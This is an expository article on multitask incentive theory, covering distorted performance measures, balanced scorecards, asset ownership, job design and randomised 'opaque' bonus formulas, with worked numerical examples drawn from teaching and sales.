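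According to Kaarbøe and Olsen's *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (2006), Baker used this trade-off to explain three puzzles. One is that firms sometimes give little weight to a measure with a high signal-to-noise ratio. An employer who had to choose one measure would choose a moderately noisy B over A, even though A has no noise. Another is the choice between paying for inputs, such as hours or calls made, and paying for outputs, such as profit. Inputs tend to resemble A because they are easy to record but only loosely related to the benefit, while outputs tend to resemble B.

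An informative measure gets worse once money depends on it. A school system may learn a good deal from standardised tests without using the scores to motivate teachers. While nobody earns anything from the scores, they rise mainly because teaching has improved. Once teachers can earn a bonus for higher scores, their effort moves along g, and some of the gain comes from coaching. A close relationship between scores and learning before the bonus is therefore weak evidence that the scores are safe to reward, as the records of US job training programmes also show.

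### Adding a second measure

With one performance measure, the employer can choose how much effort the agent makes but not how he divides it between tasks. Corts (2007) gives the example of a salesperson who also looks after customers. If the firm has only sales figures, it cannot change the balance between selling and customer care, whatever commission it pays.

Feltham and Xie allowed for several measures. The agent's effort is then a combination of their arrows, so two measures that point in different directions let the employer reach any division of effort between two tasks. Suppose the employer has both A and a noiseless B, and she pays 1 for each point on B and deducts 1 for each point on A. A unit of the first task adds 2 points to B and 1 to A, so the agent earns 2 − 1 = 1 for it. He also earns 1 for a unit of the second task. Each payment equals what the work is worth, and the surplus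 reaches 1. The rate on A is negative, although A counts useful work, because paying on B alone would reward that work too much.

When rσ² for B is 5, the best rates are 2/3 on A and 1/6 on B. The surplus is then 0.58, which is higher than with either measure alone but still far from 1.

Suppose a contract already pays the best rate on one measure, and a second measure has unrelated noise. Adding a small rate on the second measure is worthwhile if that measure responds on balance to tasks that the agent is doing too little of. If it responds on balance to tasks that he is overdoing, a small deduction is worthwhile instead. The risk premium depends on the square of the rate, so a small rate or deduction adds almost nothing to it.

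Measure A is useless only when these effects cancel, which happens when rσ² for B is 1. The best contract on B alone then makes the agent do one unit of the first task, which is the ideal amount, and half a unit of the second. Although A tracks the first task without error, it adds nothing because effort on that task needs no correction.

A measure's weight in the contract is a poor guide to its quality. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) found in *Balancing Performance Measures* that, when pay depends on several measures, making one more sensitive to the agent's actions does not necessarily raise its best weight, even if it is perfectly congruent with the firm's outcome. One reason is that the weight depends on the measure's scale. For a congruent measure with g = (1, 1) and rσ² = 2, the best rate is 0.5. If each unit of effort added two points instead of one, with the same noise, the best rate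 would fall to 0.4 because each point would represent less work, but the surplus would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

A measure that tracks only gaming can still be valuable. In the coaching example, suppose an inspector could count units of coaching exactly. The school could then pay 1 for each point of test score and deduct 1 for each unit of coaching. The teacher would do one unit each of reading and arithmetic and no coaching, and the surplus would return to 1.

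### Balanced scorecards

In 1992 the management writers Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the balanced scorecard, a short list of financial and non-financial measures that a firm derives from its strategy. They were wary of turning the list into a pay formula, because a manager might earn a large bonus by far exceeding a few targets while missing the others. They suggested paying no bonus unless the manager reached a minimum level on every critical measure.

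Budde gave "balanced" a precise definition to test this worry. A set of measures is balanced if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing the true benefit or another measure. Measure A is not balanced on its own, because an agent who does one more unit of the first task and one less of the second raises A without changing the benefit. A and a separate count of the second task together form a balanced set.

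Budde proved that if the agent is risk-neutral and the measures are balanced, a linear contract based on them leads him to choose the ideal effort on every task. A manager with such a contract may still earn a lot by luck while falling short on some objectives, but he can't do so by misdirecting his effort. Budde concluded that theory did not support Kaplan and Norton's worry about formulas, as long as the firm chooses the right weights.

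But his definition of balance is hard to meet because it covers every action open to the agent. If agents can game a measure in a way the firm has not thought of, the firm cannot know whether its scorecard is balanced. To find the right weights, it would need to know how each action affects each measure. The result also leaves out risk. Every noisy measure in the formula adds to the risk premium, and a long scorecard may contain many of them.

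Many of the measures that would complete a scorecard are also hard to use in a contract. Accounting standards govern profit figures, but no similar standards govern surveys of customers or employees, so a firm that disliked a survey's result could dispute it. Budde showed that if a scorecard has no redundant measures, leaving any one of them out of the contract makes the ideal unattainable.

A supervisor can take such information into account at her discretion. This relies on a relational contract, a promise that no court could enforce but that the firm keeps because breaking it would lose the employee's trust. Budde found that a formula combined with discretionary rewards may still achieve the ideal, but only if the firm puts enough weight on the future for its promise to be credible.

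Better objective measures can weaken that promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that no relational contract is feasible if objective measures are close enough to perfect. A firm then has little to lose by breaking its word, because it can fall back on a formula that works nearly as well.

An employer can also have a supervisor gather additional performance measures. Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* compares this with the employer investing in those measures herself, and shows that delegation is better when the measure she gets for free is distorted enough.

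Discretion also means that a distorted measure can influence people who earn no bonus from it. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that good test scores may persuade a school that a teacher is talented, and so lead to a higher salary later or to better classes. Removing the bonus therefore does not remove the whole incentive to teach to the test. In their model, concern for reputation may pull effort towards a quality signal that is poorly related to the benefit. The employer may then do best to keep monetary rewards high on another measure to draw the agent's attention back. In that case, more distortion can call for stronger incentives, the reverse of the usual result.

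### When tasks differ in difficulty

The angle between f and g is a reliable test of a performance measure only if all tasks are equally hard and do not interact. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proved that among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the congruent one is sure to be best only under those conditions. An earlier version was called *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, a reply to Kerr's title.

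Suppose the two tasks are still worth 1 each, but the first is now ten times as costly, so the agent's cost is 5a₁² + ½a₂². One measure has g = (1, 1) and is perfectly congruent. Another has g = (0.2, 1.4) and mostly reflects the second task. The two vectors have the same length, and rσ² is 2 for both measures, so their signal-to-noise ratios are equal.

The congruent measure yields a surplus of 0.20 and the distorted one 0.25. The agent will do very little of the first task at any reasonable pay rate, so much of the congruent measure's sensitivity to that task is wasted. The distorted measure responds mainly to work he is willing to do more of, so it motivates more effort for the same exposure to luck. Without noise, the congruent measure would be better, at 0.55 against 0.51.

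Schnedler's general formula makes the best measure lean towards the easy task. If the first task costs c times as much as the second, the ratio of its weight to the other's in the best measure is

(f₁/f₂) × (ρ + r) / (ρ + cr)

where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the first task is worth nine times as much per unit but costs a hundred times as much, and ρ equals r, its weight is only about 0.18 of the other's. The best measure can therefore lie almost at right angles to the benefit, but the result is less strange than it looks. An employer who could direct effort herself would ask for only about 0.09 units of the hard task for each unit of the easy one.

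Schnedler adjusted the signal-to-noise ratio for how hard the agent finds each task, so that sensitivity to an easy task counts for more than sensitivity to a hard one. With this adjustment the ordinary intuition holds again, and a congruent measure is the best among those with the same ratio. However, the employer must know how hard the agent finds each task, and an agent who expects his answer to affect his pay has a reason to misstate it.

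Budde's 2006 paper extended the point to tasks that help each other. In his example, only the first task has value, but each task makes the other easier, so the ideal division of effort is two parts of the first task to one part of the second. One measure tracks the first task alone, and another, with twice the noise variance, responds equally to both. Their ordinary signal-to-noise ratios are the same. When risk is no concern, the second measure preserves three-quarters of the ideal surplus, rather than the half predicted by the angle, because effort on the second task makes the first easier. If the agent is sufficiently risk-averse (r above 2 in the example), the employer prefers the second measure despite its distortion.

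Two people in the same job may therefore need different measures. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) shows that the ranking of measures can change from one agent to the next when agents find different tasks easy. In the earlier example with measures A and B, suppose rσ² for B is 1. For an agent who finds the two tasks equally hard, B yields a surplus of 0.75 and A yields 0.5. For a colleague who finds the second task ten times as hard, B yields 0.43 and A still yields 0.5. A firm that used B for both would get less surplus from the second agent than it would with A, because B rewards him for a task he finds very hard.

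An employer can also hire people who already care about what it measures poorly. *Misaligned agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) models a firm that measures some aspects of performance much better than others, and whose managers divide resources using information that only they have. The firm does best by hiring managers who care more than it does about the poorly measured aspects. It can then offer strong bonuses for the well-measured ones and rely on the managers' own preferences to keep them from neglecting the others. Chaigneau suggests that this explains why companies committed to environmental and social goals often hire chief executives who believe in those goals, yet tie little of their pay to them.

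## Dividing tasks, limiting outside work and assigning ownership

When nobody can measure the frame-maker's care of the saws, only a piece rate of zero keeps them in order. The firm has other remedies that don't require a better measure of care. It can sell him the saws, forbid the activities that draw him away from its work, or make a colleague responsible for the saws. Holmström and Milgrom analyse all three in their 1991 paper.

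### Who should own the saws

Suppose the frame-maker divides his time between making frames and maintaining the saws. The firm can measure his output of frames, with some error. Maintenance raises the future value of the saws, which nobody can measure well enough to put in a contract. Accountants usually avoid measuring it by writing equipment down on a fixed schedule, but the owner of the saws still gains or loses by their condition. As with the home contractor, the burden of the work depends only on the worker's total time, and he works a certain amount willingly.

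If the firm owns the saws, any piece rate leads the worker to spend all his time on frames, while on a fixed wage he divides his time as the firm asks. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract for an employee, provided that both activities matter enough that the hours he works willingly, divided sensibly between them, are worth more than the best he could do on one alone.

If the frame-maker owns the saws, he has his own reason to look after them, and without a piece rate he would spend all his time on maintenance. A firm that uses an independent contractor therefore has to pay him for the frames he makes (Proposition 2 in the 1991 paper).

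In an invented example, h units of time spent on either activity are worth 4√h. Working T units in total costs the worker ½(T − 2)², which is lowest at T = 2, so he willingly works two units.

| Arrangement | Time on frames | Time on saws | Surplus before risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm owns saws, fixed wage | 1 | 1 | 8.00 |
| Firm owns saws, full piece rate | 3.13 | 0 | 6.44 |
| Worker owns saws, no piece rate | 0 | 3.13 | 6.44 |
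| Worker owns saws, full piece rate | 1.75 | 1.75 | 9.46 |

A worker who owns the saws and earns the full piece rate does the ideal amount of both activities, but he is exposed to luck in the frame count and in the value of the saws. An employee on a fixed wage bears neither risk. If the two risk premiums total less than 1.46, the worker should own the saws. If the premium for the saws alone is more than 1.46, the firm should own them, whatever piece rate it could offer.

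More noise in either quantity, or more risk aversion, therefore favours employment. Noise in the frame count matters even though an employee's pay does not depend on it, because the alternative to employing him is a contract with a strong piece rate, and noise makes that contract expensive.

The leading theories of ownership at the time relied on assets that are worth more inside one business relationship than outside it, which gives the parties something to fight over later. Holmström and Milgrom instead assume that contracts cover everything the parties can observe and that courts enforce them perfectly. Ownership matters in their model because it is the only way to make the worker bear a change in value that nobody can measure. They apply the idea to sales forces and fast-food franchises, where they also consider work that benefits only the principal, such as promoting new products. An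 independent representative spends no time on such work, so the more valuable it is, the stronger the case for using employees.

The zero piece rate for employees depends on perfect substitution. With a more general quadratic cost, an employee may earn some commission, but always less than a contractor would. Holmström and Milgrom argue that a similar result holds even when the agent is barely risk averse, as with a large sales agency, if both parties supply inputs that are hard to observe. If the inputs are equally important and equally costly, the profit should go to the party whose input is harder to measure.

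### Banning private business

Many employers forbid personal telephone calls during working hours. Limiting them to 2% of the day would be kinder, but much harder to enforce. Holmström and Milgrom therefore model an employer who can either allow a private activity or ban it outright.

Each hour of work is worth p to the employer and earns the employee α through a noisy performance measure. The employee works until another hour costs him α, so α alone determines his total hours, including those he spends on private activities. He spends time on each permitted private activity until another hour of it is worth only α to him. Allowing an activity therefore takes time from the employer's work hour for hour, and the amount of time it takes depends only on α.

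The employer takes the employee's enjoyment into account because he will accept a lower fixed wage for a job with more freedom. She should allow an activity if an hour of it is worth more to him, on average, than p, the value of an hour of lost work. Proposition 3 follows because a higher α makes him stop each activity sooner, while another hour of it would still be worth a lot to him. This raises the average value of the hours he spends on it, so more activities are worth allowing.

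Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $20 to the firm. The first quarter of an hour he spends on family phone calls is worth $12 to him, and further calls are worth nothing. He also runs an online shop. The first quarter of an hour he spends on it is worth $15 to him, and further time is worth $8 an hour, up to three hours in all.

| Activity and bonus rate | Time he spends | Worth to him | Work lost to the firm |
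|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, $5 an hour | 15 minutes | $12 | $5 |
| Shop, $5 an hour | 3 hours | $37 | $60 |
| Shop, $10 an hour | 15 minutes | $15 | $5 |

At a bonus of $5 an hour, the firm should allow the calls but ban the shop. The shop is worth more than the calls for any given amount of time, but the worker would spend too much time on it. At $10 an hour he would stop working on the shop after a quarter of an hour, so the firm should allow both.

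Holmström and Milgrom connect this to an old management principle, that authority and responsibility should go together. An employee whose pay depends heavily on his results can have more freedom, because every hour he wastes costs him money. If his performance can be measured perfectly, α equals p and he can do whatever he likes. Their model also predicts that people who work from home, where bans are hard to enforce, will depend more on performance pay.

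Proposition 4 adds the choice of rate. If s is the extra work that a small rise in the rate brings, per unit of the rise, the best rate is

α = p / (1 + rσ²/s)

This is the one-task formula with 1/s in place of C″. Noisier measurement makes a high rate costlier relative to a low one, so the best rate falls and the employer bans more activities, including some she would allow if she could see his effort. On this view, rigid bureaucratic rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, rather than a failure of management. Holmström and Milgrom include collusion between employees and lobbying of superiors among the activities such rules restrain.

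The argument assumes that every hour of work is worth the same amount, p. If each additional hour is worth less than the last, the rate still falls as noise increases, but banning one activity changes the case for banning another. The employer might then permit an activity when the rate is low but ban it when the rate is higher.

### Instruments that belong together

Freedom and incentive pay reinforce each other. An employee who is allowed private activities can take time from them when the rate rises, so effort responds more to the rate (s is larger) and, with quadratic costs and benefits, the best rate is higher. A higher rate also lets the employer allow more private activities.

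Holmström and Milgrom (1994) built on this idea in *The Firm as an Incentive System*. They treat strong incentive pay, workers' ownership of assets and freedom from direct control as complementary, meaning that using one raises the gain from using the others. The three should therefore rise and fall together across jobs. A firm that copies only one element of a successful arrangement may do worse, as in the saw example. Starting from a fixed wage, adding a piece rate alone lowers the surplus from 8 to 6.44, and so does selling the worker the saws without a piece rate. Doing both raises it to 9.46, before the cost of risk.

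Ownership may also matter because, as Holmström later argued in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, control over physical assets gives control over who may make contracts concerning them. A chief executive can then set the rules for everyone who does business inside the firm and restructure their incentives, which helps to explain why employees rarely own assets. But workers' right to leave is also a useful incentive and a check on abuse of this power, so one firm should not necessarily own everything.

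Schöttner and Upton (2023), in *When Should a Firm Employ its Workers?*, start from the legal rule that a firm can dictate how an employee carries out an assignment, but not how a self-employed worker does. They find that employment typically makes the work too demanding, while self-employment leaves it not demanding enough.

### One person per task

The firm's third remedy is to change the job. If different teachers taught basic skills and thinking skills, a bonus for test scores could not draw anyone away from teaching thinking skills. Holmström and Milgrom study the general problem with two identical workers and a very large number of small tasks. Each task has its own measure, the noise in each measure is unrelated to the noise in the others, and the burden on a worker depends only on the total time he works.

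Proposition 5 is that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. By the equal compensation principle, a worker who contributes even a little to a task must be paid the full rate for it, and so bears the full risk. If two workers share a task, the firm has to expose both to the noise in measuring it.

The proof starts from any arrangement in which two workers share tasks and assigns each shared task to just one of them. With enough small tasks, this can leave each worker's total time and the time spent on each task unchanged. Each worker's pay no longer has to depend on the tasks he gave up, so risk is lower while output and the cost of effort stay the same.

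### Sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure

Proposition 6 covers how to divide tasks between two workers when one works longer hours. That worker finds an additional hour more tiring, so he needs a higher incentive rate on everything he does. Since the risk premium multiplies a task's noise variance by the square of the rate, a noisy task carries a smaller premium when the worker with the lower rate does it. The worker with the lower rate should therefore get the tasks with the most noise per hour required, and his colleague should get the rest.

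Suppose a frame workshop has two workers and four tasks, and r is 0.1. Cutting takes 3 hours and assembling takes 2, and the measure of each has a standard deviation of one hour of work. Finishing takes 2 hours and customer advice takes 1, and the measure of each has a standard deviation of three hours. A worker's cost for T hours is ½(T − 2)² dollars, so his rate has to be T − 2 dollars an hour for him to work T hours.

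| First worker's tasks | Second worker's tasks | Hours | Cost of effort | Risk premiums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting, assembling | Finishing, advice | 5 and 3 | $5.00 | $1.80 | $6.80 |
| Cutting, finishing | Assembling, advice | 5 and 3 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Cutting, advice | Assembling, finishing | 4 and 4 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |

The top two rows have the same hours and the same rates, $3 for the first worker and $1 for the second. They differ only because, in the second row, the worker with the high rate has a noisy task. In the bottom row the hours are equal, so both rates are $2, and swapping equally long tasks between the workers would change nothing.

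The bottom row has the lowest cost of effort but is worse overall than the top row. Holmström and Milgrom prove in Proposition 7 that equal hours are never best in their model unless all tasks have the same noise per hour. Suppose two workers put in equal hours and one has all the noisy tasks. Moving a little of his work to his colleague hardly changes the total cost of effort, because their last hours are equally tiring. But it lowers the rate on the noisiest tasks and raises it on the least noisy, which reduces risk. Two people with identical abilities should therefore have different jobs, one with accurate measures, strong incentives and long hours, and the other with noisy measures, weak incentives and shorter hours.

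The theorem assumes tasks small enough that work can be reassigned in tiny amounts. With four indivisible tasks, an equal split can be best, as it is in the example when r is below about 0.045. Holmström and Milgrom concede that the need to equalise workloads may reverse some of their conclusions. They also note that some tasks cannot be separated. Speed and care in making frames, for example, cannot be assigned to different workers, because a worker who makes frames quickly can always make them badly.

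### When workers should help each other

The case against sharing tasks assumes that each hour a worker spends on one task is taken from another. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, reached the opposite result for two large tasks, where effort on one does not make the other harder and the first bit of effort on each is almost no burden. Paying a worker a very small rate on a colleague's task then brings some help and adds almost no risk.

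The colleague will respond by easing off, since his own effort adds less when somebody else contributes. This free riding loses some output, but his lower effort is also cheaper to motivate, and Itoh shows that the saving is larger than the loss. Both workers should therefore be responsible for both tasks. This result differs from Proposition 5 mainly because of the cost of effort. If a worker has to give up time on a well-paid task to help, a very small rate will not induce him to do so, and the fixed cost of risk returns. The case for sharing then carries over directly only if that fixed cost is small enough.

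Encouraging workers to help each other can also conflict with reducing the risk in their pay. If regional luck affects two salespeople's results in the same way, the employer can make each one's pay less risky by lowering it when the other does well, but this gives each a reason to sabotage the other. Itoh finds that cooperation is better when the correlation between the two results is below a cutoff, and competition is better above it. If the employer cannot keep the workers apart and the two tasks are about equally hard to motivate, cooperation is better however strong the correlation.

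An employer can gain further when workers can see each other's effort. Suppose two equally risk-averse workers each earn $4 for every unit they produce, and the employer switches to paying each of them $2 for every unit that either produces. If they can watch each other and keep a private agreement, they will choose the effort that is best for the pair. A unit still earns the pair $4, so they work as hard as before. But if their luck is unrelated, the variance of each worker's pay halves. Itoh shows that the employer gains nothing from such side agreements if the workers know no more about each other's effort than she does.

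### One measure for several tasks

Proposition 6 also assumes that each task has its own measure. Many firms have only a total, such as the profit of a branch. In *Job design, delegation, and cooperation* (Itoh 1993), the firm sees only the sum of effort on two tasks plus noise. If it hires a specialist for each task, two people have to bear the noise in that total, but if it hires one generalist, only one does.

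Suppose each task costs ½a² when a worker does it alone, a unit of effort on either task is worth 1, and rσ² is 1. Two specialists produce a surplus of 0.5. A generalist produces 0.67 if effort on one task does not make the other harder, but only 0.25 if the tasks are perfect substitutes. The generalist is better as long as a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other by less than about 0.24. If the firm could see effort directly, it would hire specialists whenever effort on one task made the other any harder.

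The owner might also do one of the tasks herself. Itoh shows that giving the worker a larger share of the total as an incentive then weakens her own incentive to work. When the total is measured accurately enough and effort responds readily to pay, she does better to delegate both tasks.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) survey multitask theory and treat the grouping of tasks as one of its open problems. They separate effort substitution, in which work on one task leaves a worker less time for another, from conflicts between tasks. They also object to assuming effort substitution when comparing ways of dividing work. If one task makes another more tiring, moving a task between workers changes how tiring their other work is, as well as their incentives.

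Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, adopted their assumption of separate costs and found a case that contradicts Proposition 6. A firm has two customers, and each needs selling and customer care. The firm can measure only its sales to each customer. In an invented example, a unit of either activity is worth 1 to the firm, but selling adds three points per unit to sales while care adds one.

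If each salesperson has one customer, the best rate is 0.4. Each then does 1.2 units of selling and 0.4 of care, and the firm's total surplus, before accounting for risk, is 1.6. If one person sells to both customers and the other looks after both, the firm can pay the seller a third of a unit per point and the carer a full unit. Both then do the ideal amount, and the surplus rises to 2. Neither task is measured separately, but when the tasks are split, each worker's measure responds to only one thing he does.

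Team members bear more risk because each one's pay depends on both customers. Corts proves that teams are better if the sales figures distort effort badly enough, and that individual accountability is better if workers are risk-averse enough.

Now suppose that sales are an accurate measure for one customer and almost pure noise for the other. Following Proposition 6, one salesperson would do both tasks for the first customer and the other would do both for the second. The surplus would be about 0.8, all from the first customer. If one salesperson instead sold to the first customer and the other looked after him, the surplus would be about 1. The second customer gets almost no effort either way.

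Corts names two assumptions that explain the disagreement. First, people in the 1991 model do some work willingly on a fixed salary, so a worker with only hard-to-measure tasks is still worth employing, whereas Corts's salespeople do nothing without incentive pay. Second, the worker with the accurately measured tasks in the 1991 model has a separate measure for each one, so his incentives have no distortion left to correct. Corts's salesperson still has a single measure for two tasks.

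Holmström and Milgrom claimed that assuming a separate measure for each task does not limit their analysis, because the tasks can always be redefined to fit the measures. Corts shows that this works only if there are as many measures as tasks and the measures differ enough in how they respond to the tasks. He does not think this undermines their main results, which depend on tasks that have no measure.

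The proof of Proposition 6 also fixes in advance how much time each task will get, which rules out abandoning one. In Corts's model, the employer can abandon a task and nearly does. A manager deciding whether to put all the hard-to-measure work in one job should therefore ask whether the person in that job would do that work well on a salary.

### Jobs that depend on promises

A relational contract, such as a promised discretionary bonus, is more credible the more the firm would lose by breaking it, and that loss depends on how much work the employee does. Schöttner (2008), in *Relational Contracts, Multitasking, and Job Design*, studies three tasks with a single imperfect measure that can be written into a contract. Giving an employee another task strengthens the informal agreement with him, so broad jobs are best when the measure badly distorts incentives within a two-task job. This is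 more likely if those two tasks are substitutes. Under Proposition 6, distortion between tasks is a reason to separate them.

The best way to divide tasks also depends on how patient the firm is. Ishihara (2020), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, finds that splitting tasks between several employees reduces the misallocation of effort but makes the firm's promises harder to keep. Separation is best if and only if the parties put enough weight on the future. Some tasks may be left unassigned. *Optimal job design in the presence of implicit contracts* finds a similar trade-off for teams. Joint responsibility reduces the multitask problem but can weaken the firm's promises, so only firms that care a great deal about their reputation choose it.

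Gürtler finds that an employer in a lasting relationship with her staff is less likely to delegate both of two tasks than one who can use only formal contracts, because doing one task herself lets her rely much more on informal promises. In *Relational contracting and endogenous formation of teamwork*, the best arrangement is either specialisation with no help between workers or teamwork with a lot of it. A firm can motivate specialists strongly by comparing their results, but it has to give up those comparisons if it wants them to help each other, and a little help doesn't make up for the loss.

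## Keeping the reward formula unpredictable

An employer who worries about gaming can hide how much each performance measure will count, without changing the measures or the job. Economists call this an opaque scheme because the worker does not know the weights when he chooses his effort, as he would in a transparent scheme. A teacher who does not know whether her bonus will depend on reading or arithmetic scores has a reason to teach both.

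### Unseen examinations and hospital targets

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which topics their examiners would pick. They would then need to study everything, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

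*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) proposed something similar for the National Health Service in England. In 2001 the government began rating each NHS trust, a local health organisation, from zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). For the first two years managers knew the government's priorities and key targets, but not exactly how it would assess them. A new regulator then gave in to demands for openness and published the list of targets during the year. Some people wanted the full formula published before each year began, which Bevan and Hood compared to marking every speed camera with its operating hours and the speed that triggers it.

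They wanted the weights on different targets to be unpredictable. In a story they admit may be apocryphal, a Soviet nail factory made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager had not known whether the planners would count tonnes or nails, he would have had to consider both. They wanted unpredictability only as part of a broader mix of controls, since too much of it would lead managers to treat their ratings as a lottery.

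They compared an unpredictable formula to an unseen examination, where the safest course is to study the whole syllabus. Developers keep some tests hidden from AI systems for a related reason. But the analogy holds only if the student wants to avoid risk. Suppose an examiner will pick one of two topics at random, and the student finds one of them easier. If he cares only about his average mark, he should spend all his time on the easier topic, because each hour there raises it more. He will study both only if he also wants to avoid a terrible mark.

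### Teachers who know which subject is easier

Ederer and colleagues build on the 1991 model and its linear pay, but in their version the agent knows which task he finds more tiring and the principal doesn't. In an invented example, a school tests pupils in both reading and arithmetic. Ann finds arithmetic 10% more tiring to teach than reading, and Ben finds reading 10% more tiring than arithmetic. Half of the teachers are like Ann and half are like Ben, but the school can't tell them apart.

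If Ann's teaching adds e points to her class's reading score and h points to its arithmetic score, the effort costs her the equivalent of (e + 1.1h)²/20 dollars. Luck also moves each score, independently in each subject, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Each teacher would pay about $20 to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose them $100. On a fixed salary, neither makes any effort to raise scores.

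The school wants balance, so a point in whichever subject lags behind is worth $7.50 to it, and a point in the other is worth $2.50. In the paper's notation, λ is 1.1 (the harder task is 1.1 times as tiring as the other) and δ is 3 (the lagging task is three times as valuable as the other).

### Why a published menu fails

If the school knew each teacher's preferences, it could pay Ann $4 for a reading point and $4.40 for an arithmetic point, and pay Ben the reverse. By the equal compensation principle, Ann would then be indifferent to how she divided her effort. Ederer and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so she would add about 19 points in each subject.

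Since the school doesn't know, it has to offer both contracts and let the teachers choose. Ann's contract would leave her $80 better off after the cost of her effort, before counting risk. Ben's contract pays $4.40 for reading, which she finds easier to teach. If she takes it and teaches only reading, she is $97 better off, with the same risk. So Ann takes Ben's contract and Ben takes Ann's, and each teaches only one subject.

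The school could add $20 to the fixed wage in Ann's contract, which would bring Ann back. But Ben already preferred that contract, and the extra $20 makes him like it even more. No other choice of wages and rates works either. Call the contract meant for Ann A and the one meant for Ben B. To get Ann to teach both subjects, A must pay more for arithmetic, so it is always worth more to Ben than to Ann. In the same way, B is always worth more to Ann than to Ben. If both teachers chose the right contract, it would follow that:

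Ann's value for A ≥ Ann's value for B > Ben's value for B ≥ Ben's value for A > Ann's value for A

This is impossible, because A cannot be worth more to Ann than it is worth to her. So no menu of transparent straight-line contracts can get both kinds of teacher to work on both subjects.

If the school publishes its rates, it has two options left. It can let every teacher specialise, or it can get one kind of teacher to do both subjects and pay the other kind extra, because the other kind could take the contract meant for their colleagues. The second option is better when balance between the subjects matters enough to the school.

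The difficulty remains even when the teachers are nearly alike. If both found the two subjects equally tiring, one contract with equal rates would get balanced work from both. With a difference of even 0.1%, no menu of contracts gets balanced work from everyone, and the school's gain drops abruptly if balance is valuable enough. A school that slightly misjudged the difference would see a similar drop.

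### A coin toss between two formulas

Now suppose the school announces two formulas and promises to choose between them by a fair coin toss after the teaching is done. One pays β per reading point and kβ per arithmetic point, and the other swaps the two rates. The number k lies between −1 and 1, and a lower k makes the formulas more different. As long as k is below 1/λ and the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, he works on both tasks. His efforts on the easier task, e, and the harder one, h, then satisfy:

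e + λh = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

e − h = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k))

The first equation determines total effort. One more point in each subject raises pay by β(1 + k) however the coin lands, and the teacher adds effort until the extra burden equals that amount. The second equation determines the gap in effort between the subjects, which shrinks as the teacher's risk aversion r rises.

Suppose the school pays $8 a point on the test the coin selects and nothing on the other, so k is 0. With money in thousands of dollars and scores in hundreds of points, β is 0.8 and r is 4. The right-hand side of the first equation is 0.8/2.1, or 38.1 points. The gap is ln(1.1)/3.2, or 3.0 points. Ann therefore adds 19.7 points in reading and 16.7 in arithmetic, and Ben does the reverse.

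Ann's bonus averages $158 if the coin picks reading and $134 if it picks arithmetic. She could teach only reading at the same cost of effort, adding 38.1 points. Her average bonus would rise by about $7, but she would get either $305 or nothing, a gamble she would pay $44 to avoid. Teaching arithmetic as well insures her against the coin flip, leaving a smaller gamble that she would pay only 28 cents to avoid.

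She doesn't balance her effort perfectly because arithmetic is more tiring. If the coin lands on arithmetic, she earns less, so an extra dollar matters more to her. She evens out her effort until a dollar in that case is worth 1.1 times as much to her as a dollar in the other case, which offsets the extra 10% of effort.

| Scheme | Points in easier subject | Points in harder subject | School's net gain per teacher |
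|---|---|---|---|
| School knows each teacher's preference | 19 | 19 | $96 |
| Coin toss, $8 a point on one test | 20 | 17 | $76 |
| Best published menu | 31 for half the teachers, 13 for the rest | 0 for half the teachers, 13 for the rest | $52 |
| Every teacher specialises | 23 | 0 | $29 |

Choosing the best k and β would add less than a dollar to the gain from the coin toss. Raising k makes the teacher less careful to balance her effort, but it also spreads her pay over two tests, so bad luck on one matters less. The formulas should be more unequal when the school cares more about balance and when the tests are more accurate. They should also be more unequal for agents who mind risk less, if the cost of noise stays the same, because it takes a bigger gamble to persuade them to balance their effort.

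The same reasoning applies to jobs with many tasks. Ederer and colleagues find that paying for a small, randomly chosen subset of tasks works much like lowering k, and it saves the cost of measuring the rest. In his 2006 study of school tests, Lazear assumed that a test can cover only some topics. Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights can help even when the school can test everything.

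### Where the coin toss wins

Ederer and colleagues prove that the best coin-toss scheme beats every transparent menu in three limiting cases, provided that the principal values balance enough:

- The agents have only a very slight preference between tasks. They then balance their effort almost completely under any coin toss, and the principal can make the two formulas nearly identical.
- The agents are extremely risk-averse and the measures are extremely accurate. The agents then insure themselves almost fully, even if they find one task much harder.
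- Spreading pay over both measures does little to reduce risk, either because the measures are accurate or because the same luck affects both. The principal can then set k close to −1, so that the formula pays for one task and deducts almost as much for the other.

In each case the principal's gain comes close to what she would get if she knew every agent's preference. For less extreme cases, Ederer and colleagues compared the schemes numerically. The coin toss did better when the agents' preferences were weak, when they were more risk-averse and when the principal cared more about balance between the tasks. It also did better when the performance measures were more accurate or their random errors were more closely correlated.

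### Where a published formula wins

A suitable transparent contract always beats the coin toss in three situations. In the first, the agent has no relevant secret, either because the principal knows which task he finds easier or because he finds them equally tiring. She can then get balanced work by setting the right rates, without the coin toss. In the second, the agent is not risk-averse enough for the coin toss to make him work on both tasks, so it adds risk without changing where he works. In the third, the principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between tasks (δ is no greater than λ), so it is efficient to let him specialise.

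A transparent menu can also do better outside these situations. If Ann and Ben found their harder subject 60% more tiring instead of 10%, the school would gain about $24 per teacher from the best coin-toss scheme and $29 from letting each of them specialise.

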